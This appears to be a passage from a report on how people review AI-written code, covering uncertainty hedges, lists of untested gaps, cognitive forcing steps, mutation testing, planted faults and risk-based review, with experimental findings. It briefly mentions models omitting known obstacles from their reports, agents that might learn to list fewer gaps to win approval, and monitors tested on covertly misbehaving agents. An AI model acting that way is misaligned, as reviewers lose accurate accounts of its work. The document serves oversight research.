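| What people saw | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 65% | 78% |
| An answer, in the group with no hedges | 33% | 89% |
| A first-person hedge | 52% | 89% |
| No hedge, in the group with some first-person hedges | 44% | 92% |
| An impersonal hedge | 48% | 83% |
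| No hedge, in the group with some impersonal hedges | 33% | 95% |

Hedges made people much less likely to accept a wrong answer, but people who saw a hedged wrong answer still did worse than people who saw no answer. There was no sign that hedging some answers made the unhedged ones seem safer. People who saw hedges on some answers accepted no more of the unhedged wrong answers than the group with no hedges did, and with first-person hedges they accepted fewer. These estimates come from separate statistical models, so small differences between them mean little.

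Much of this benefit may not carry over to code. Someone who distrusts a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question can choose the other one, but a reviewer who distrusts the billing function still has to find out what is wrong with it. The evidence on whether the hedges also made people investigate is mixed. In the group with first-person hedges, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. But Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in the use of sources between the groups that saw AI answers.

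Hedges may prompt more checking when a check takes one click. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave people a button that opened the source of an AI's answer. People used it for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of the others. Only six people took part, so the result is weak evidence and mainly a reason to run a larger study.

A newer experiment modelled on Kim's found that showing uncertainty did not improve people's accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people similar medical questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Average accuracy was 65.7% in the group that saw no measure and between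 61.7% and 64.8% in the other groups.

The scores for each step most resemble a gap disclosure, because they attach doubt to particular claims. They seem to have reduced checking. Participants who saw them opened the supplied links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Shading on words instead made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% compared with 67.4%).

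People who saw a score for each step may have judged the answer from the scores instead of consulting an outside source. A reviewer could likewise take a thorough-looking list of gaps as proof of careful work and approve the change without checking any of the gaps. But participants who checked less were about as accurate as the rest, so the checks they skipped may not have improved accuracy much. The scores also came with a diagram of the model's argument, and the diagram alone could explain the drop in checking.

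The scores were the model's guesses about its own reliability, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such guesses are often too confident when the answer is wrong. A gap disclosure can instead rest on a fact that people can check in a log, such as whether a test ran. This is an advantage, but people may still not act on the information. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes the earlier research as showing that some kinds of information about uncertainty help and others don't.

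### What people conclude about the unlisted parts

A notice about one part of the work may make the other parts look safer. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. About half the participants saw no warnings. The rest saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six randomly chosen false headlines and no label on the other 18.

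The label made the six headlines seem modestly less accurate. It also made the unlabelled headlines, both true and false, seem somewhat more accurate than they did to people who saw no labels. The researchers call this increase the implied truth effect.

The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and used a more noticeable "FALSE" label. Unlabelled headlines again benefited from the warnings on other headlines. A third group saw "FALSE" on some false headlines and "TRUE" on some true ones, and for them the effect disappeared and even slightly reversed. Many people who saw only warnings said they thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines, but far fewer of those who also saw "TRUE" labels thought so.

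Pennycook and colleagues also show mathematically that a perfectly rational reader would display the effect. The same reasoning applies to a list of gaps. Suppose a reviewer believes that half of a program's behaviours have been tested, and that the list names 60% of the untested ones. For every 100 behaviours, the list leaves out all 50 tested ones and 20 untested ones. The chance that an unlisted behaviour has been tested is therefore 50 in 70, or about 71%, up from 50% before the reviewer saw the list. The reviewer can reasonably worry less about that behaviour, but would be wrong to treat it as certainly tested.

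If the report also lists what the tests covered, the reviewer can tell that a behaviour on neither list has an unknown status, just as an unlabelled headline did for people who saw both "TRUE" and "FALSE" labels. A gap disclosure for the billing function would therefore be safer if it also listed approved and cancelled charges as covered by the tests.

The chatbot results don't show the same effect for wrong answers, so the effect may depend on the kind of notice. People may assume that a fact-checker's labels come from a systematic inspection, and so take a missing label as a sign that the item passed. A chatbot's statement that it is unsure sounds less systematic. A list of unverified gaps is probably more like the fact-checker's label, because it looks like the product of an audit.

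### Key matters in audit reports

Financial auditors already use their reports to draw attention to key audit matters, which are issues they considered especially significant in examining a company's accounts, such as how the company valued its unsold stock. Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018), in *The Informational Value of Key Audit Matters in the Auditor's Report*, tracked readers' eye movements to see how descriptions of these matters affect reading. They compared reports with zero, one or three key audit matters, and varied whether the report outlined the procedures the auditor had used for each.

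When the auditor's report included key matters, participants reached the related information in the accounts sooner and gave it relatively more attention. When the report listed several, they also gave less attention to the rest of the financial statements. This is more direct evidence than the line counts from code review experiments that pointing readers to some parts draws their attention away from others.

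The experiment measured attention, not missed errors, so it doesn't show that the readers did worse. Turning to the most significant matters first may be sensible. Key audit matters also differ from gaps. The auditor has worked on a key audit matter and describes it because it was difficult or important, whereas a gap disclosure describes work that nobody did. Reading less about a matter that an auditor has examined is therefore less risky than ignoring an untested refund.

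For code, displaced reading is worth accepting if the list points to enough of the faults. Let s be the share of silent defects that lie in the listed gaps, g the rise in the detection rate for those defects, and l the fall in the detection rate for all the others. The disclosure increases the number of defects found if

s × g > (1 − s) × l

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers find 30% of silent defects without a list of unverified gaps. With a list, they find 80% of the defects in the listed gaps but only 20% of the rest. The list then raises overall detection if it covers more than one sixth of the defects. Detection rises to 50% if the list covers half of them and falls to 26% if it covers a tenth.

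This counts all defects as equally harmful. If the unlisted ones do more damage, the list has to cover more. The experiments on highlights are relevant to g, and those on headlines and audit reports are relevant to l, but nobody has measured g or l for gap disclosures in code. s depends on who writes the list.

### Lists with gaps of their own

A program can compile part of the list of unverified gaps without any judgement, by reporting which jobs the system skipped and which lines the tests never ran. This part is hard to embellish, but it can't include unwritten requirements or missing code. To report that no test covers a refund, someone has to compare the tests with what the function should do.

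An agent can make that comparison, but not reliably if it has misunderstood the task. An agent that believes refunds don't affect the balance could honestly list the untested currency conversion and never mention refunds. A reviewer who relied on that list would then look away from the fault. OpenAI also found that its newest models sometimes omitted known obstacles, which is another reason not to rely on the agent alone.

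Disclosure might also make whoever writes the list less careful. The European Accounting Association's research summary *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)* notes experimental evidence that auditors may be less sceptical when their report includes key audit matters. A developer or agent who can write "refunds not tested" may similarly be less likely to test refunds. This is easy to check for an agent by comparing how many tests it runs with and without an instruction to list its gaps.

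### Notices that people ignore or obey too strictly

Reviewers may stop reading notices that appear on every change. In the highlighting experiment, one participant said one program had so many highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it." In Skitka's flight simulations, putting the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid did not reduce omission errors.

A gap disclosure has a better chance than either, because a good one changes with the work. "No test includes a refund" is new information about one pull request, whereas "Please review carefully" is the same everywhere. But agents could easily start using stock phrases, such as "not tested in production", that apply to almost everything. The experiments on hedges and highlights can't show how quickly reviewers would tire of either kind, because each person took part in only one session of about an hour at most.

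The opposite risk is that a team treats every stated gap as a reason to block the change. Many practitioners already say they would block an AI-written change that they couldn't verify in time. If a report covers fifteen checks, and each independently has a 5% chance of ending without an answer, about 54% of changes will have at least one open question. Blocking all of them would stop more than half of the team's work, and most of those changes might be fine.

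Authors would soon learn that listing fewer unverified gaps gets a change approved faster, and an agent trained on approvals could learn the same. Tool makers that compete for users may have a similar incentive to admit less doubt. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system afterwards (2.91 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale).

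A team can limit both problems by deciding in advance which gaps matter. It could require a person to run one example when a billing program's refunds are untested, and require nothing for an untested colour setting. To decide this, the team needs to know how much harm a failure would do, which the list of gaps doesn't show.

### Labelling code as AI-assisted

Some platforms and teams already label AI-assisted work, and people can easily mistake the label for a disclosure about quality. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the label's effect with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the accompanying message said that the author had used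 AI, and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. The estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.034 in standardised units, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.061. But engineers rated identical code as better, and its author as more competent, when they thought a senior engineer had written it.

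Three earlier studies had found a penalty for using AI. In one, reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code, so Butler and colleagues suggest that the penalty fades once AI becomes normal. Some reviewers may also have overlooked the AI label. Their written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the label and 7 of 236 without it, which shows that some reviewers noticed the label but not how many.

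The experiment doesn't test the effect of disclosing gaps. The label described how the author had worked but omitted what nobody had checked, and it gave reviewers no specific input to try or line to read. The main outcomes were reviewers' opinions of the code and its author, and the number of comments is a poor measure of how many faults they found. Partway through, the researchers also began requiring at least one comment, because some reviewers had left none on code with planted bugs.

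Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, two of them taken from the experiment by Spadini and colleagues on reviewers' comments. Researchers could use a similar set-up to compare, fairly cheaply, how many bugs engineers find when they see no test results, passing tests, or passing tests plus a list of what was not verified.

Other evidence suggests that knowing AI wrote the code may affect how people review it, even if it doesn't affect their ratings. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners reported using different kinds of checks on difficult logic in AI-written pull requests, but not more kinds. Some said they would ask the agent to explain suspicious logic, or split the change into smaller parts. These general precautions might lead someone to the missing refund, but the label gives no reason to look there.

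### Pass, fail and unknown

One proposed format would put unverified items in the report itself instead of in a separate notice. AIRA, the inspection framework by Parris, has fifteen checks for code that hides its own failures. A reviewer marks each check in one of three ways:

| Mark | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | The code fully meets the requirement | Nothing further for that check |
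| FAIL | The code violates the requirement | The reviewer records the file, the line and a description |
| UNKNOWN | Nobody can tell without running the code or getting more context | On critical code, the team treats it as a conditional failure until a person has checked |

Parris insists that UNKNOWN does not mean safe. The format shows both what passed and what remains open, so it should reduce the implied truth effect among the fifteen items. Someone who sees thirteen passes and two unknowns doesn't have to guess whether the thirteen passed.

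Two of the checks always need human review: whether separate parts of the program handle the same task inconsistently, and whether someone can trace an output back to its source. The automatic scanner can't settle either question, so every report it produces on critical code will leave both open. Disclosing this is honest, but people learn to skip a notice that appears on every report. The disclosure is more useful if it includes why each question is open and what would answer it, rather than just the word UNKNOWN.

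The format can't show a gap that none of its checks covers. AIRA doesn't check for general mistakes in a program's logic, so the billing function could pass every automated check and still leave out refunds. A team would have to think of its own items, such as "a full refund returns the balance to zero", and add them.

Parris presents three studies of AIRA, all of which ran the scanner on code. In the most rigorous, the scanner found 0.435 serious problems per file in 955 files attributed to AI and 0.242 in 955 files written by people. These figures measure how often code contains patterns the scanner flags. Nobody has measured whether reviewers who see an UNKNOWN investigate it, ignore it or become less careful about everything marked PASS.

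## Review procedures that do not depend on a notice

Reviewers can easily skip even a good notice. A team can instead change the review procedure itself, so that reviewers work differently regardless of the report's contents. Researchers have tested most such procedures on other tasks, but hardly any on people reviewing AI-written code.

| Procedure | Where the main evidence comes from | Evidence from people reviewing AI-written code |
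|---|---|---|
| The person judges before seeing the AI's review | X-rays of dogs, product ratings | Apparently none |
| Extra steps make people think before accepting | Meal planning | Apparently none |
| Claims come with a cheap way to test them | Mazes | Indirect, from the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues |
| The team plants known faults | Airport screening practice | Single-session experiments that measured detection, not whether planting faults sustains it |
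| People fully read only the risky changes | A test of AI monitors | Opinions and proposals, not counts of missed faults |

### Judging before seeing the AI's review

If an AI reviewer's comments steer how people read the work, a team can hide the comments until the human reviewer has recorded their own findings. Tufano and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend it because developers in their experiment added little to GPT-4's reviews. They expect it to help reviewers find more issues, but not to save time.

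*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test on professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI tool's verdicts alongside the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the verdicts and could revise their diagnosis.

| | AI verdicts shown with the image | AI verdicts shown after a first diagnosis |
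|---|---|---|
| Findings the AI flagged: radiologist reported them | 71% | 65% |
| Findings the AI did not flag: radiologist reported them | 7% | 8% |
| Real findings the AI missed: radiologist missed them too* | 27% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

(*Only for kinds of finding on which experts tend to agree.)

Judging first made the radiologists less likely to go along with the AI's flags, but it barely changed what they did when the AI flagged nothing. In either order, they missed about a quarter of the findings that the AI had missed. This suggests that the procedure may do little to counter the effect of clean results on reviewers, although an experiment with 19 people could easily have failed to detect a useful difference.

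The radiologists who judged first also revised only 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with the AI's flags, although the AI was more accurate (94%) than they were. Judging first may therefore make people less likely to accept an AI's corrections as well as its mistakes.

Code review has an advantage here because a reviewer can submit their own comments and the AI's together. If the reviewer had kept every correct comment, adding the AI's comments to a finished human review in the GPT-4 experiment would have raised the share of planted issues found from 50% to between 54% and 71%, under the two assumptions used earlier.

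*First Impressions* (2026) also supports putting the AI second. AI summaries of product reviews swayed people's opinions more when they came before the reviews than when they came after. The reviews themselves had the same influence in either position.

Hiding test results is harder than hiding comments. If a team sends code to reviewers only after the tests pass, they know the result even when it isn't shown. The team could send failing code too, but then reviewers would waste time reading code that doesn't work.

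### Steps that make people think

Asking for a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing, adding a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" do this in medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and recommended a swap. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended replacing a different one. Participants could still see the missed ingredient in the photograph, so the mistake resembles a code review that raises a small problem and misses the serious one.

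Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

| Correct choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate advice | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. But they did not improve accuracy across all the meals, because people given these steps also did worse when the AI was right, by about five points on a rough calculation. The three steps did not differ significantly, so deciding first has no clear advantage over a short wait.

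Participants found the system more complex when it included a forcing step. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Jarmak points out that a team that judges forcing steps by user satisfaction will tend to remove the ones that work. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

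In code review, a forcing step could be a question that the reviewer must answer before approving. Jarmak argues for questions that require specific evidence, rather than "Have you reviewed this?", which anyone can answer with a tick. For the billing function, the question might be "Which transactions did you try, and what was the balance?" A reviewer could truthfully answer that they tried a charge of 20 and got a balance of 20, and still miss the refund mistake.

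A step that makes people think doesn't tell them what to think about. This is a serious limit, because most people who missed a defect in the coding experiment were already making some effort but lacked the right test.

The benefit may also wear off. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that most tests of forcing steps have taken place within single sessions. Jarmak expects that some experienced reviewers would learn to type meaningless answers.

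### Claims that are cheap to test

Giving people better material to check may work better than making them think harder. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, with 474 people in all, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. Some people saw only part of the explanation for an AI's suggestion, so they had to work out the rest. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the full explanation did better still.

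In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, much like the earlier rule for when a careful reading is worthwhile. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

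In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which took much more work to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the route. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help. They contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

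These results suggest that people often accept wrong answers because checking takes too much effort, so people should check more often when checking is easier. In the earlier invented example, an $80 reading wasn't worth doing after independent tests had passed. A two-minute check that costs $4 and finds a tenth of the faults would save about $9, so it would be worth doing.

Property-based testing makes some of these checks easy. A person writes a rule that the program should always obey, and a tool generates and tries many inputs to find a counterexample. For the billing function, the rule could be that a charge followed by an equal refund leaves the balance unchanged, and the tool would find a counterexample on its first try.

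The tool can also find rare inputs that a person would be unlikely to try. Suppose it generates pairs of one-hour classes that start at random minutes between 9:00 and 18:00. Only about one pair in 300 is exactly back to back, but 1,000 pairs have about a 96% chance of including at least one.

But the tool detects only mistakes that break the rule. A careful reviewer might require that the merged slots cover the same minutes as the original classes and that no two slots overlap. The faulty room function satisfies both rules, because joining two back-to-back classes doesn't change which minutes they cover. The reviewer would see thousands of inputs pass and still not know about the defect.

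### Why large changes are harder to test

The maze is an unusually favourable case. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall must be right, whereas a program that works on one example may fail on the next. The drawn routes were also always accurate, so they showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong. An agent that has misunderstood how refunds work can't point out its own mistake in this way.

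The time needed for checking also grows quickly with the size of the change. If a change affects 20 behaviours and each takes two minutes to try, trying them all takes 40 minutes. But some faults appear only when two behaviours combine, such as refunding a charge made in another currency. There are 190 possible pairs, and trying them all at two minutes each would take more than six hours.

Coding agents make this worse by writing long changes. Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches were consistently longer than the reference solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Jarmak notes that someone reviewing a large change with weak tests has to work out how it behaves across many files and guess at unwritten requirements. A longer explanation from the agent gives the reviewer more to read but doesn't make any claim easier to test.

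On the cost-benefit account, many reviewers will then approve the change without much checking. The maze results fit this prediction, since people without a drawn route accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. Splitting a large change into smaller ones would reduce the effort of checking, as long as someone also tests how the pieces work together. Newman and colleagues found that developers considered it especially useful to move the burden of review to an earlier stage of the work.

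### Faults planted on purpose

Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. A code review system could insert a known fault into a change and record whether the reviewer finds it. This would give reviewers feedback they rarely get, and the team would learn how many faults its reviewers miss.

It is unclear whether planted faults would keep code reviewers alert for months. The code review experiments used them to measure detection in a single session. Participants in the coding experiment improved between rounds, which is the best hint that feedback helps, but practice could also explain the improvement.

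Measuring a reviewer's detection rate takes many planted faults. If a reviewer finds 10 out of 25, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 23% to 59%. With 40 out of 100, it still runs from about 31% to 50%. A team would probably have to pool its reviewers' results. It should also count objections to sound code.

Software can produce the faults. In *The Verification Gap*, the newsletter writer robbyb910 describes mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program, such as flipping an operator or moving a boundary, and checks whether the program's tests detect them. The technique is meant to evaluate the tests, but a change they miss is usually a silent defect, so a team could also use such changes to test reviewers.

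Mutation testing could even expose the wrong comparison sign in the room function. The tool would change `<=` to `<` and the tests would still pass, which would show that no test covers back-to-back classes. Someone could then ask which version is right. The method is much less useful for the billing function, which has no line about refunds for the tool to change.

Planted faults have the same weakness when used to measure people. A reviewer who keeps finding flipped operators may learn to look for them, and would seem to improve without getting better at noticing missing requirements. The system must also remove every planted fault before the change is merged, so the merged version differs slightly from the one the reviewer approved.

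### Full reading for risky changes only

Some developers think people should stop reading routine code altogether. Lavigne (2026), in *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code*, says an experiment convinced him that he doesn't have to read all AI-written code line by line, as long as he always verifies it. The verification can be fully automated. According to a short summary of the paper, he combined property-based and mutation testing on a problem about as simple as a beginner's exercise, which is much simpler than a billing system.

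The practical argument is stronger than this experiment. *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (JetBrains, 2026) says that every line a language model writes looks equally confident, so a cautious reviewer has to read them all, which becomes unworkable as agents write more. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, proposes that reviewers put effort into each part of a change in proportion to its risk. The proposal is based on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43, which don't show whether reviewers would find more faults. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues also rated prioritising reviewers' attention among the most useful strategies.

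Suppose a team has 20 hours a week to review 100 changes and, as in the earlier example, reviewers catch half of the remaining faults in a change with every ten minutes of reading. If they spend 12 minutes on each change, they catch about 56% of the faults. If they spend an hour on each of the 20 riskiest changes and skip the rest, they catch 98% of the faults in those 20. The second plan catches more faults if the 20 changes contain more than about 57% of all the faults.

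Jarmak cites one test in which people reviewed only the cases that an automated monitor had flagged. This raised detection by about 15% compared with human oversight of everything, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The test involved agents that misbehave covertly, not ordinary mistakes in code.

The main objection is that the sorting step can miss the same defects as the checks. Suppose a system rates a change low-risk when the tests pass and the AI reviewer has no comments. Silent defects, by definition, get past both. If the sorting is no better than chance at finding them, the 20 selected changes contain 20% of the silent defects, and the team catches about 20% instead of 56%. The team could catch even fewer, because a clean result makes a change less likely to be selected for reading.

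A team can avoid much of this by sorting changes by how much harm a failure would do, which doesn't depend on the checks. Reviewers would then read the billing function in full because it handles money, even if every check passed. Jarmak also suggests considering whether the team could reverse the damage and how unfamiliar the change is. But people can misjudge harm too. A small change to a shared date function may look routine even though the billing program relies on it.

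Teams can also direct reviewers' attention within a single change by choosing the order of its files. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people reviewed the same files in different orders. People were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. Putting the riskiest file at the top takes almost no effort, though reviewers will presumably pay less attention to the files at the bottom.

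To find out what the sorting misses, somebody has to read a random sample of the changes that would otherwise get only machine checks. If 2% of those changes contain a serious fault and a careful reading finds 60% of such faults, a reviewer who reads 50 changes has only a 45% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 250 changes, so finding no faults in a small sample is weak evidence that the sorting works.
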